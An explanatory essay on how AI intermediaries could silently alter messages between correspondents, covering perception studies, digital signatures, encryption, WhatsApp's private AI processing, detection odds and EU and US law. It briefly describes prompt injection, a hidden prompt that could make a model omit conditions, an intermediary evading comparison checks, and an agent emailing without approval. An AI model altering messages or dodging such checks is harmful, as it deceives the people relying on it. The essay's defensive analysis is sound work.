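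*Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback* (Lind, Hall and colleagues, 2014) reports results from 78 Swedish speakers who named the colours in which words appeared on a screen. The words were names of colours, which makes the task harder. Participants heard their own voices through sound-blocking headphones. The software recorded them saying "grå" (grey) and "grön" (green), and later played back one of these words at the moment they said the other. The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen.

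People missed 68 per cent of the substitutions when the timing was nearly perfect, within a window of 5 to 20 milliseconds, and 44 per cent when it was less accurate. These figures leave out everything after a person first noticed a substitution, since anyone who had caught one would be listening for more. Few of those who noticed were certain about what had happened.

When people missed a substitution, they also tended to accept the inserted word as their own. In 85 per cent of these cases, they reported having said the word, corrected themselves, or explained later that they had been correcting a mistake, even though they had answered correctly each time.

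A companion paper, *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring*, by the same team, argues that speakers often begin a sentence with only a rough idea of what they will say and learn the rest partly by listening to themselves. On the more conventional view, speakers check their words against a finished message, so a wrong word should stand out. The experiment fits the newer theory better, but Lind and colleagues accept that there are limits. For example, someone who names a picture of a cat and hears "mat" would probably reject the word because it makes no sense.

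The two Swedish words also sound alike, and each lasted only a moment, whereas Daniel can reread an email for as long as he likes, so the two-thirds figure can't be applied to written messages. But he will rarely reread a message within seconds of writing it, and is more likely to look at it weeks later, when he has forgotten the exact words.

Research on "choice blindness" is more relevant to that situation. The term describes people's frequent failure to notice when someone misrepresents a choice they made earlier. *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) reviews how researchers extended this work from everyday preferences to eyewitness memory, the identification of suspects and false confessions.

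In *Memory blindness* (2016), Kevin Cochran and colleagues showed people slides of a crime. Participants then reported the details in one experiment and picked a suspect from a line-up in another. The researchers later showed them altered versions of their own reports, then tested their memories again. The first experiment had 186 participants, according to Scientific American's *Picture this*, which also reports that people can fail to notice the changes and may even form false memories that match them.

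If the same happened with emails, Daniel might read in his sent folder that he had promised free delivery, assume he had forgotten, and come to remember making the promise. Ana would remember it too, because she had read it, so neither would have any reason to dispute the altered text. But people usually care more about a promise that costs them money than about details in a slideshow, so Daniel should be harder to persuade than the participants were.

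### Language models in live chat

The older chat tools followed fixed rules that were often clumsy. In the 2003 experiment, the program that identified nouns and verbs was wrong in about 30 per cent of the cases researchers checked. The later script that split sentences between two apparent authors had to skip messages with personal pronouns, because splitting them would make "I" refer to the wrong person.

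A current language model could easily read the whole conversation, write a replacement message that fits it, imitate the sender's style, and keep track of which version each person had seen so that later messages didn't expose the first change. It is much less clear how people would react, because no published experiment appears to have had a language model secretly rewrite messages between two people and measured how many noticed.

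Several recent experiments come close to secretly altering live conversations. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, participants saw the model's suggestions on a green background and chose whether to send them, so the sender approved every message. In the South Korean group discussions, the AI reworded juniors' messages without the seniors' knowledge, but the juniors had agreed to this, and the researchers weren't testing whether the seniors would find out.

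Researchers now have better tools for such work. *Dyadic* (Markowitz, 2026) presents a platform on which up to ten people can talk by text or voice, and researchers can use it without programming. An AI can take part under a human name, pausing a few seconds before it replies, without the others being told that it is an AI. Researchers can give two people in the same conversation different instructions without either knowing that they differ. During the conversation, they can also have an AI suggest replies to one person, send their own messages, or ask survey questions. None of these methods changes a message that a participant has already sent.

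The survey questions could nevertheless solve one problem with the earlier experiments, which asked people what they had noticed only after the conversation was over. A researcher could secretly remove a condition from a message and ask both people a minute later what they had agreed to. If their answers differed, the change would have worked, whether or not either person noticed anything odd.

### Outside the laboratory

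Most of these conversations lasted 10 to 15 minutes and had no later consequences. Participants sat apart and could not check a message through another channel during the chat. Real correspondents have more chances to discover an alteration. If an intermediary changes the delivery day, Ana will know by Monday that something has gone wrong, though she may still blame Daniel. But if it removes an apology or makes a friend sound slightly colder, she may never discover the change.

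The experiments also make people more alert than they would be at home. Participants in psychology experiments often expect a trick, which may be why six of the 20 students in the uncrossed chats thought a stranger had written to them. People going through fifty emails on a phone have less reason to be suspicious and less time to think about each one.

The stakes are harder to allow for. A person who could lose €500 should read more carefully than one chatting about Oprah Winfrey, but researchers can't ethically test this by sabotaging a real sale or friendship. Ana would worry most about a plausible sentence with one condition missing. That change falls between an inserted "umm" and an obviously absurd message, and no experiment has measured how often people notice it. If the sentence fits what she already expects, she'll probably miss the change on first reading. She might still discover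 it the next time she and Daniel speak, if one of them mentions the deposit.

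## Signatures, encryption and comparing copies

Ana can easily miss a changed sentence because she has only one version of it. A computer with both versions can find a single changed letter, and email and messaging systems routinely run checks of this kind. These checks are meant to verify message integrity, which means that a message has not changed between two specified points. How well a check protects Ana depends on where those points are.

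### How a digital signature works

A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a text. A toy version could add up each letter's place in the alphabet, so that "Friday" becomes 63 and "Monday" becomes 72. If the hash should be 63 and Ana's computer gets 72, something has changed. This version is easy to cheat because any rearrangement of the letters in "Friday" also adds up to 63. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

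A hash alone won't stop an intermediary, which could change the message and then replace the hash to match. A digital signature prevents this with a pair of keys. Daniel keeps the private key secret and lets anyone have the public key. To sign a message m, his computer calculates

signature = Sign(private key, hash(m))

Ana's computer hashes the message it received, m′, and runs

Verify(public key, hash(m′), signature)

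If m′ differs from m by even one letter, the check fails, and an intermediary can't make a new signature without the private key. A valid signature therefore shows that the text hasn't changed since somebody with the private key signed it. It doesn't show that Daniel read the text before it was signed, or that he was the one using the key.

### Signatures on email

Mail servers add the most common kind of digital signature on emails, using a standard called DKIM. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) describes how it works. Daniel's provider hashes the body of his email. It then hashes that result together with selected header fields, such as the subject, and signs the second hash with its own private key. Ana's provider looks up the public key in the domain name system and repeats the calculation.

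DKIM thus usually protects the email between the two providers, but Daniel's provider could change the text before signing it, and Ana's could change it after checking the signature. Crocker and colleagues state that a valid signature shows only that the hashed content hasn't changed since signing. A signer can also choose to hash only the first part of the body, which would let someone add a sentence at the end without breaking the signature.

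The standard doesn't require providers to reject an email that fails the check, and it advises software that assesses the sender to treat a failed signature as if it were missing. This is sensible, since a mail server can also break a signature by making a harmless correction. But an altered email may then look to Ana like any other email, unless her provider has stricter rules.

S/MIME and OpenPGP are older standards that let Daniel's own mail program sign the message and Ana's program check it, so no server in between can change the text unnoticed. Both of them have more work to do, because S/MIME normally relies on certificates from a trusted authority and OpenPGP users have to find and check each other's keys. DKIM was designed to avoid both requirements, which helps to explain why a joiner's emails are likely to have only a DKIM signature. If Daniel's provider stores his private key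 for him, the signature again protects the message only from the provider onward.

### What end-to-end encryption adds

In *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI*, Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) explain that end-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The platform passes on text it can't read. Confidentiality is the core property of end-to-end encryption. Integrity, which they define as protection against undetectable changes "during transit", is a separate property that modern apps usually add. The Signal protocol, for example, provides both.

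These protections depend on Daniel's phone having the right public key for Ana. If the platform gave him a false one, it could unscramble his message, change it and scramble it again with Ana's real key. To guard against this, WhatsApp keeps a directory of its users' public keys. The company can add entries but can't secretly remove them. *Public Report* (Bakos Lang, 2023) describes a review of the software that lets an outside auditor check this directory.

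Many encrypted apps also offer deniability, which means that nobody, including the recipient, can prove to a third party who wrote a message. This protects people whose private remarks might be used against them. But if Daniel and Ana dispute the deposit, the encryption won't help Ana prove what Daniel sent, though an S/MIME signature could.

### One missing condition in three places

Suppose Daniel approves "I can deliver on Friday, but only if the deposit arrives by Wednesday", and something removes everything after "Friday". The table shows what happens if his program signs or encrypts messages and Ana's program checks them.

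| Where the condition disappears | What could remove it | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| After Daniel approves the text but before his program signs or encrypts it | A hacked mail program or a faulty inbox agent | Valid |
| In transit | A mail server or an intruder on the network | Fails |
| After Ana's program has checked or decrypted the message | A summariser, a translator or a hacked phone | Valid |

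Ana wants to know whether the displayed text means the same as the approved text, but the signature check compares the version Daniel's program signed with the version Ana's program received. Of the three changes, it catches only the one made in transit, because only that one happens between signing and receipt. In the first case, the text is changed before signing, so the signature is valid but covers the wrong sentence. In the third, Ana's program could correctly mark the email as authentic while she reads a summary that omits the condition. With DKIM, the unprotected stretches are longer because they include the providers' own servers.

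AI assistants normally work in the first or third place, because they need readable text. Knodel and colleagues point out that a model could produce nothing useful from the encrypted message alone, so the sender's or recipient's device has to supply a readable copy. Encryption can't prevent this, just as a sealed envelope can't stop a friend from showing your letter to someone else. But a phone can send copies automatically, and most users would find this very hard to detect.

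A technique called fully homomorphic encryption allows a computer to work on text without decrypting it. Knodel and colleagues cite an estimate by the company Zama that running an average-sized language model this way cost about $5,000 per word. They recommend processing messages on the user's own device where possible. That is good for privacy, but neither method would make a summary more accurate. A model on Ana's phone can also leave the deposit out of its summary, and may do so more often, since phones can run only fairly small models.

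### How WhatsApp summarises encrypted messages

WhatsApp has built one of the most elaborate systems for giving AI access to encrypted messages. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the problem it addresses: Meta's servers can't read or alter WhatsApp messages, but summarising them typically requires sending readable text to a server.

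Meta's solution is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a server whose contents even the owner should be unable to see or change. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) explains the steps. When Ana asks for a summary, her phone connects through an outside company, Fastly, which hides her internet address from Meta. The server's chip then signs a report that includes a hash of the software in the sealed area. Ana's phone checks that another company, Cloudflare, has recorded that software in a log. The phone sends the messages only after this check, encrypted so that only the sealed area can read them.

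This extends integrity to the third place in the table, since it should stop Meta's staff or an intruder from changing the messages or the software during summarising. But it shows only that the recorded software produced the summary, so every check will still succeed if that software makes a mistake about the deposit.

The design also makes it hard to give one user a special version of the software, because Meta shouldn't know whose request it is handling. That is valuable protection against targeted tampering. However, while Meta lets eligible researchers inspect the programs, it keeps the models and the system prompts (the standing instructions to the model) private and logs only their hashes. In principle, a prompt could tell the model to leave out conditions whenever a message mentions a particular person. Everyone would get the same prompt, and outsiders would see only a new hash.

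There is no sign that Meta has done this. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, read the prompts then in use and found them suitable for their tasks. But outsiders can't tell from a hash whether a later prompt is equally harmless.

### Comparing messages by phone

Daniel could ring Ana and ask her to read out what is on her screen while he looks at his own copy. Unlike a signature, this check can detect changes made at any point between the text being approved and being displayed.

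The difficulty is how many messages they would have to compare. Suppose an intermediary alters a fraction a of all messages at random. One comparison finds nothing with probability 1 − a, and n comparisons all find nothing with probability (1 − a)^n. The chance of finding at least one alteration is therefore

1 − (1 − a)^n

If the intermediary alters one message in 1,000, Daniel and Ana would have a 2 per cent chance of finding an altered one by comparing 20 messages, which is about as many as they have exchanged. They would need to compare about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance, which would take nearly six years at ten a week.

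A large group is much more likely to detect tampering. If 10,000 users each compare one message, the chance that at least one of them finds an alteration is 99.995 per cent, and on average they will find ten. Random tampering on a large scale should therefore be hard to hide, provided that people compare messages and report any differences instead of assuming that a friend made a mistake.

People can also miss a difference with both copies in front of them. If Daniel says "So, Friday?" and Ana answers "Yes, Friday", they have compared only the day. Let q be the share of alterations that people recognise when they compare copies. The chance of finding one becomes

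1 − (1 − qa)^n

If Daniel and Ana recognise only half of the altered messages they compare, they need about 6,000 comparisons instead of 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Ana should read her version aloud before Daniel describes his, because otherwise she may hear what she expects. Comparing hashes by computer would avoid these mistakes, but it works only when the two texts should be identical. A translation or summary has a different hash from the original even if it is accurate.

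Targeted tampering is a bigger problem, because the formula assumes that every message has the same chance of alteration. Suppose a service has a million users and an intruder alters one in every 100 messages sent to ten of them. If 10,000 randomly chosen users each compare one message, the chance that any of them finds an alteration is only about 0.1 per cent, even though tampering is ten times as common for the ten targets as in the earlier example.

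An intermediary that reads the messages could also avoid the check. If Daniel emails Ana, "Let's compare tomorrow's messages by phone," the intermediary can leave tomorrow's messages unaltered. Comparing test messages has the same weakness, since nobody gains anything by altering "This is a test." In either case, the chance of finding an alteration could be close to zero however many messages Daniel and Ana compare.

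Daniel and Ana can improve their chances of finding an alteration by checking messages that somebody might profit from changing. If the intermediary altered only the message about the deposit, checking one of their 20 messages at random would find the change 5 per cent of the time, while checking that message would find it every time, as long as they read out the condition. The phone call also has to be a separate channel. If the live translator they use for the call is the one that translates their emails, the same fault could affect both.

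### The original and the changes

The simplest remedy is to keep the original message beside the displayed text. Ana could tap the summary to see the sentence it came from, and the program could check the signature on that sentence. The original has to come straight from her mailbox, because an assistant that supplied both texts could change both. The main drawback is that reading the original takes the time the summary was meant to save, so most people probably won't look at it unless something seems important or odd. The original alone also won't help Ana if she can't read English.

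Another remedy is to show what changed. Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, propose this for mail servers in a draft standard. Under their proposal, a server that changes an email attaches a "recipe" for restoring the previous version. Suppose Ana's company adds a warning banner as line 1, which moves Daniel's three lines to lines 2 to 4. The recipe would include

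{"c": [2, 4]}

which means "copy lines 2 to 4". If a server had deleted the line about the deposit, its recipe would have to supply the missing words. Ana's provider could then rebuild Daniel's email and compare it with the original hash. A server that lied about the missing words would fail the check, because the rebuilt text wouldn't match.

The proposal makes an exception for a server that declares it can't restore the earlier body, and leaves the recipient's provider to decide whether to trust that server. That may be fine for a company the recipient has hired to filter mail, but it would also let a server report a rewrite without revealing the old wording. The recipes record only changes that mail servers make, so they wouldn't show a change that Daniel's assistant made before the first signature or one that Ana's assistant made after delivery. Ordinary readers also won't benefit unless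 mail programs display the differences.

Recording edits can also harm privacy. In *Re*, an email to the group developing the standard, Moccia (2026) objects that recipes would pass on material that a server had deliberately removed, such as confidential text or a dangerous attachment. Every later recipient and archive could get a recoverable copy.

Rewriting tools can show changes more easily, because they have both the draft and the new version. They could highlight every difference before the user sends the message. But a thorough rewrite may produce 30 highlights, 29 of them harmless. Listing changes to dates, amounts, refusals and conditions separately would be more useful, though the software might miss one.

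### Logs and audits

When two people disagree about a message, a log can show where it changed. A useful log would record the text the sender approved, the text that left the sender's account and the text on the recipient's screen. It has to be outside the assistant's control, since an assistant that has made a mistake may describe its own actions wrongly.

WhatsApp offers something close to this for its AI features. According to Meta, users can export a report of the messages they shared with the system, its responses and the evidence about which software ran. Ana could use it to compare a summary with the messages it was based on. But the reports are off by default, so she would have to turn them on before anything went wrong. They also show the latest available version of each message and leave out any that have since disappeared. The WhatsApp app produces the report, so Meta has control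 over it, although the AI model does not.

A log of private messages also gives thieves something new to steal. Storing only hashes would reduce the risk, because the log would not contain Daniel's words, and he could still show later that his copy matched it. But short messages are easy to guess. Anyone who saw the hash could calculate the hashes of "Yes" and "No" and see which one matched, unless the system mixed a secret random number into each message before hashing it. Under the strict definition that Knodel and colleagues use, end-to-end encryption should keep outsiders from learning even information derived from a message.

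Independent audits can examine parts of a system that users never see, but they take a lot of work. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), the security firm's review of WhatsApp summaries took 115 person-days. The reviewers, Bakos Lang and colleagues, reported 21 findings, of which Meta had fixed 16 by the end of the review. One finding, which Meta addressed, was that an attacker could have kept using an old version of the software with known flaws. A second audit, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), still identified 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, which suggests that two competent teams can each miss problems the other finds.

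An audit also describes the software only as it was at the time. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that their review was time-limited and that the code was still changing. They conclude that users must trust Meta not to add malicious behaviour to the parts that aren't public, and not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly.

The biggest limitation for Ana is that the auditors were looking for privacy and security risks. They considered whether someone could hide instructions to the model in a chat message, which is called prompt injection. Because the model couldn't perform sensitive actions, they concluded that the worst result would be an incorrect summary, which they didn't consider a serious security risk. (They reported separately that such instructions might produce a link that leaked the conversation.) Their conclusion is reasonable for a privacy and security review, but an incorrect summary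 is what would cost Daniel his deposit.

Their description of the system also gives an example of an omission that no signature would catch. At the time, the Android app sent the model text messages and photo captions, while the iPhone app sent only text messages. If Daniel had put "Deposit needed by Wednesday" in the caption of a photo of the table, Ana's iPhone app would not have sent it to the model.

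An audit of accuracy would feed the system thousands of realistic messages containing known conditions and count how many of those conditions survive. A company can run 3,000 comparisons in an afternoon, which Daniel and Ana can't do. WhatsApp's anonymous connections should help, because a system that can't identify its users can't easily give auditors more accurate results. It could still detect the tests by their content, so the test messages would have to closely resemble ordinary ones.

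### Provenance labels

A provenance label records where a text came from, for example "summarised by AI". It is very easy to display but, like Google's "AI Overview" label, it doesn't show what the software changed. Ana may also stop noticing the label if it appears on every message. A missing label proves little, since a dishonest intermediary would not add one.

A better label would be signed and would include hashes of the text before and after the change. Anyone who had both versions could then confirm which tool turned one into the other, although the label still wouldn't show whether the two versions mean the same thing. Daniel would benefit from a label too. If he knew that Ana reads summaries, he might mention the deposit in the first sentence. But the label would reveal how she reads her mail, which she may prefer to keep private.

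## The law on altered messages

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that provide text-generating systems to mark the output as artificial with a provenance label that software can read. This duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and to systems already on the market then since December 2. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave the older systems the extra time. It also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but the Act's ban on manipulative AI has applied since February 2025.

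Ana may not see the mark. Providers have to make a detection tool available, but under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), it is enough that people can get a readable answer if they decide to check a text. Providers don't have to keep a history of how the text changed, so the mark, like other provenance labels, won't show that a condition is missing.

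### Which changes need a mark

Article 50(2), as reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, exempts systems to the extent that they "perform an assistive function for standard editing" or do not substantially alter the user's input "or the semantics thereof". The table applies the Commission's guidelines to some of Daniel's messages. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

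| What the software does | Does the provider have to mark the result? |
|---|---|
| Corrects "I are free on Friday" to "I am free on Friday" | No, this is grammar correction |
| Changes "I can't deliver on Friday" to "I'm afraid I can't deliver on Friday" | Probably not, this is minor polishing |
| Changes "I can't deliver on Friday" to "Friday might be tight, but I'll see what I can do" | Yes, the meaning has changed |
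| Translates Daniel's email into Portuguese | No, the guidelines list translations as exempt |
| Summarises the thread as "Daniel will deliver the table on Friday" | Yes, summaries need a mark |
| Ranks Daniel's email sixth in Ana's inbox | No, ranking creates no new text |

The exemption depends on how the text was changed, regardless of what the user asked for. When a model reversed a student's comparison while editing for grammar, it changed the meaning, so the edit would need a mark today. But software that could detect the reversal would presumably not have made the edit. A provider can mark every correction, but then Ana would learn very little from the mark. If it instead skips the corrections its software classifies as harmless, the worst mistakes will go unmarked.

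Translation has the same problem. The guidelines exempt translations without requiring them to be accurate. If the Portuguese version drops "only if", the article's own wording suggests the exemption no longer applies, because the semantics have changed. A regulator could make that argument afterwards, but a provider that follows the guidelines will leave even inaccurate translations unmarked.

The guidelines are also unclear about style. One paragraph treats any material change that affects "meaning, style or intent" as more than standard editing, while a later example refers to rewriting that changes "style, structure and meaning". A thorough rewrite that kept all of Daniel's conditions but none of his usual wording would need a mark under the first passage but perhaps not under the second. The duty does not cover single words, so a suggested reply of "Yes" needs no mark, even if much depends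 on it.

Companies can find more detailed instructions in a code of practice that the Commission published in June. The code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that signatories agree to combine several kinds of marking, including digitally signed metadata. Signing the code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, but regulators may take it into account when they set a fine. The fine for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

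Daniel himself has no duty to label his email. The Act requires users to disclose AI-written text only when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, and even then there are exceptions. The duty doesn't cover a message to a customer about a table or a letter to a friend.

### Emails that an agent sends by itself

Article 50 also requires providers to design their systems so that people know when they are dealing directly with AI. The European Commission applies this to agents that manage correspondence and expects them to disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for. If Daniel's agent confirms the Friday delivery without him, the email to Ana should state that it comes from an AI acting for Daniel. An email like the one Instinct sent for an investor without her approval would need the same notice if the product were on the EU market.

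No notice is necessary if a person has "properly reviewed" the text and sent it. The opportunity to review it is not enough. Someone who clicks "Allow" without opening the email has arguably not reviewed it properly, but the provider may be unable to tell whether a user reviewed the email before clicking.

Automated translation and autocomplete fall outside this duty, as do exchanges between two agents that no person is meant to read. That last exclusion may not cover a deal that Daniel's agent and Ana's agent make by email, because the messages sit in two people's inboxes. The safer reading is that both agents should identify themselves.

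### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, including certain kinds of deception. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide this ban into four conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
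3. The techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
4. The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

All four must be present, with a plausible causal link between them. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

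If a mail provider deliberately deleted the deposit condition and Ana booked the day off work, the first three conditions would probably be met, but a wasted day off would hardly count as significant harm. If a provider deliberately hid a child's cashew allergy from a nanny, the danger would clearly be serious enough. The allergy that disappeared in the translation experiment is a harder case, because it was an ordinary error. The ban doesn't require any human to have intended the manipulation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also points out, and it can cover manipulative behaviour that a system picked up from its training data. Even so, the word "technique" fits a translator that regularly hides allergies better than it fits one mistranslated sentence.

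Slanted autocomplete fits the second condition quite well. The Commission describes subliminal techniques as ones that can influence people who are unaware of the influence or how it works, and most users of the slanted autocomplete called it balanced. But the modest shift in their opinions would be hard to link to a particular harmful decision, and the Commission wants the bans interpreted narrowly.

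The ban is more likely to apply to an AI that pretends to be Daniel. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of systems that impersonate someone to impair other people's ability to make informed decisions about that person's identity. An intruder's AI that imitated Daniel's style and sent Ana new bank details for the deposit would come close to falling under the ban if she stood to lose enough money.

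### Permission to read and permission to change

Older laws protect the secrecy of private messages. Article 5 of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, adopted in 2002, requires member states to prohibit "listening, tapping, storage or other kinds of interception or surveillance" without the consent of the users concerned. Since December 2020 it has covered webmail and messaging apps as well as telephone companies. The AI Act does not affect the directive. Proposals to amend the directive were still under negotiation when amendments to the AI Act took effect in July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

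The US Wiretap Act prohibits the intentional interception of communications, and defines interception as acquiring their contents with a device. "Contents" includes any information about a message's "substance, purport, or meaning". Courts have generally applied the Act only to messages acquired in transit, so it offers little protection to an email that has already arrived.

Neither law specifically prohibits changing a message. This often makes no difference, because an intermediary can hardly remove a deposit condition from an email without reading it, and a stranger who reads it without permission has already broken the law. But an assistant that Ana has allowed to read her mail accesses only what she meant it to, even if it then misreports what Daniel wrote, so secrecy laws protect her much better from an intruder than from her own software.

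### When only one correspondent uses the assistant

Under the Wiretap Act, the consent of one party is usually enough, so Ana can let her assistant read Daniel's emails even though he never agreed to it. This exception doesn't apply if the person intercepting the message intends to use it to commit a crime or a civil wrong, so Ana's consent wouldn't protect someone who built a fake assistant to steal deposits. Some states are stricter, such as California, which requires the consent of all parties before someone else may read a message in transit.

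The ePrivacy Directive refers to the consent of "the users concerned", and the plural suggests that Daniel must consent too. Taken literally, that would make it very difficult to use an assistant on incoming mail. In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, then the group of EU data protection authorities, recommended that a planned ePrivacy Regulation include an exception for services that one user explicitly requests, such as translation and virtual assistants, but the regulation never became law. Ana could also argue that the directive protects messages only until they arrive, after which she may show them to anyone, as she could with a letter. That seems the more sensible result, but the directive's text doesn't clearly settle the question.

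Recent American rulings concern telephone calls more than email. In *Ambriz v. Google*, callers to the customer service lines of companies such as Verizon complained that Google's AI had transcribed their calls and suggested answers to the staff. Google argued that it was only a tool of those companies. In February 2025 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case, ruling that Google could be treated as a third party because it was allegedly capable of using the calls to improve its own models. That August, another judge let a similar claim proceed in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, about an AI that takes restaurant orders. Both were early decisions, so they established only that the claims were strong enough to continue.

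If other courts follow this reasoning, a provider's terms of service could determine whether its assistant counts as Ana's tool or as an eavesdropper on Daniel. In a 2013 case that also supports people in Daniel's position, a California judge rejected Google's argument that anyone who writes to a Gmail user agrees to let Google scan the message. None of these cases involved an altered message.

### Laws that prohibit alteration

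Computer crime law deals with alteration more directly. The US Stored Communications Act covers anyone who breaks into a mail system and thereby "obtains, alters, or prevents authorized access to" a stored message. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to make it a crime to alter computer data intentionally and without right, at least in cases that are not minor. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, an international treaty, requires its members to prohibit computer-related forgery, which includes altering data so that others will treat the result as authentic for legal purposes. Rewriting Daniel's email to change the terms of a sale fits this description well.

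A thief with Daniel's password could therefore face charges in most countries for changing a single word. If the thief altered the bank details to collect Ana's deposit, fraud laws would apply as well. But these offences require intent and usually a lack of authorisation, so they don't cover a summariser's errors or unintended bias. They may not cover a provider that tampers with mail on its own servers either. The Stored Communications Act exempts conduct that the provider has authorised, and a provider in another country could claim that its terms of service allowed the changes.

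Consumer protection law can fill part of this gap. In the EU, a company may not mislead consumers about the main features of a product, and the US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. A company that advertised its translation app as accurate while deliberately making it soften criticism of the company could be challenged under both, even if every user had given it permission to read their messages.

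The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, can also apply to honest mistakes, because it requires organisations to ensure that the personal data they handle is accurate. A stored summary that wrongly records Daniel as having promised an unconditional delivery is personal data about him, so he could ask the company responsible to correct it if he found out that it existed.

### Who answers for the message

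When an agent sends an email by itself, the person who gave it access to the account is the most likely to be responsible. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human reviewed their actions. English courts consider what a reasonable reader would have understood, and an email from Daniel's own address that agrees to Ana's price looks like an acceptance.

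The best-known decision involving an AI's promises is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from February 2024. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. Its decisions don't bind other courts, and a company that puts a chatbot on its website differs from a joiner whose agent exceeded its instructions. It isn't clear that any court ruled on a case like the joiner's in 2025 or 2026.

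A very strange promise by his agent might not bind Daniel. In 2024 the United Nations' trade law commission adopted a model law on automated contracting. Under it, the other party can't rely on an agent's action if the agent's user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. If Daniel's agent offered a €900 table for €9, Ana should realise that something had gone wrong, but she would have no reason to suspect an offer of €850. The model law has no force until a country enacts it, but ordinary rules on mistakes often lead to a similar result.

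Telegraph cases offer precedents for when somebody else changes the message after Daniel approves it. In the English case *Henkel v. Pape* (1870), a buyer telegraphed an order for three rifles, but the clerk sent "the" instead of "three". The seller, who knew that the buyer had been considering as many as 50, sent 50. The court held that the buyer had to pay for only three. In *Ayer v. Western Union* (1887), an American seller offered wooden laths at "two ten net cash", and the telegram arrived without the word "ten". The Maine court held the seller to the lower price because he had chosen the telegraph, but allowed him to recover the difference from the telegraph company.

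Portuguese law distinguishes between error and tampering. Under Article 250 of the Civil Code, a sender can cancel a statement that an intermediary transmitted wrongly if the recipient knew, or should have known, that the altered point was essential to the sender. If the intermediary distorted the statement deliberately, the sender can always cancel it. If Portuguese law governs the sale of the table, Daniel would have a stronger case for cancelling if somebody tampered with the message than if a faulty program garbled it.

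These rules concern intermediaries that carry the sender's message. If Daniel's email reaches Ana's mailbox intact and her own summariser drops the condition, he has a good argument that he told her about the deposit, because she chose to read the summary when the full text was available. It would be harder to blame her for relying on a translation that her mail program showed automatically, especially if Daniel knew that she couldn't read English.

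Correspondents can improve their legal position by agreeing on a way to check messages for changes. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, if two parties have agreed to use a security procedure and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of a change in transmission that the other would have caught by following it too. Suppose Daniel and Ana agree to use digital signatures. He signs an email that is then altered in transit, and she ignores a warning that the signature is invalid. Daniel would not be bound by the altered version.

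Whoever bears the loss may want to recover it from the software company. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for certain harm caused by defects, even without proof of negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injury caused by a missing allergy warning could qualify, but a lost deposit couldn't, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. For those losses, Daniel would have to rely on his contract with the provider or on national negligence law.
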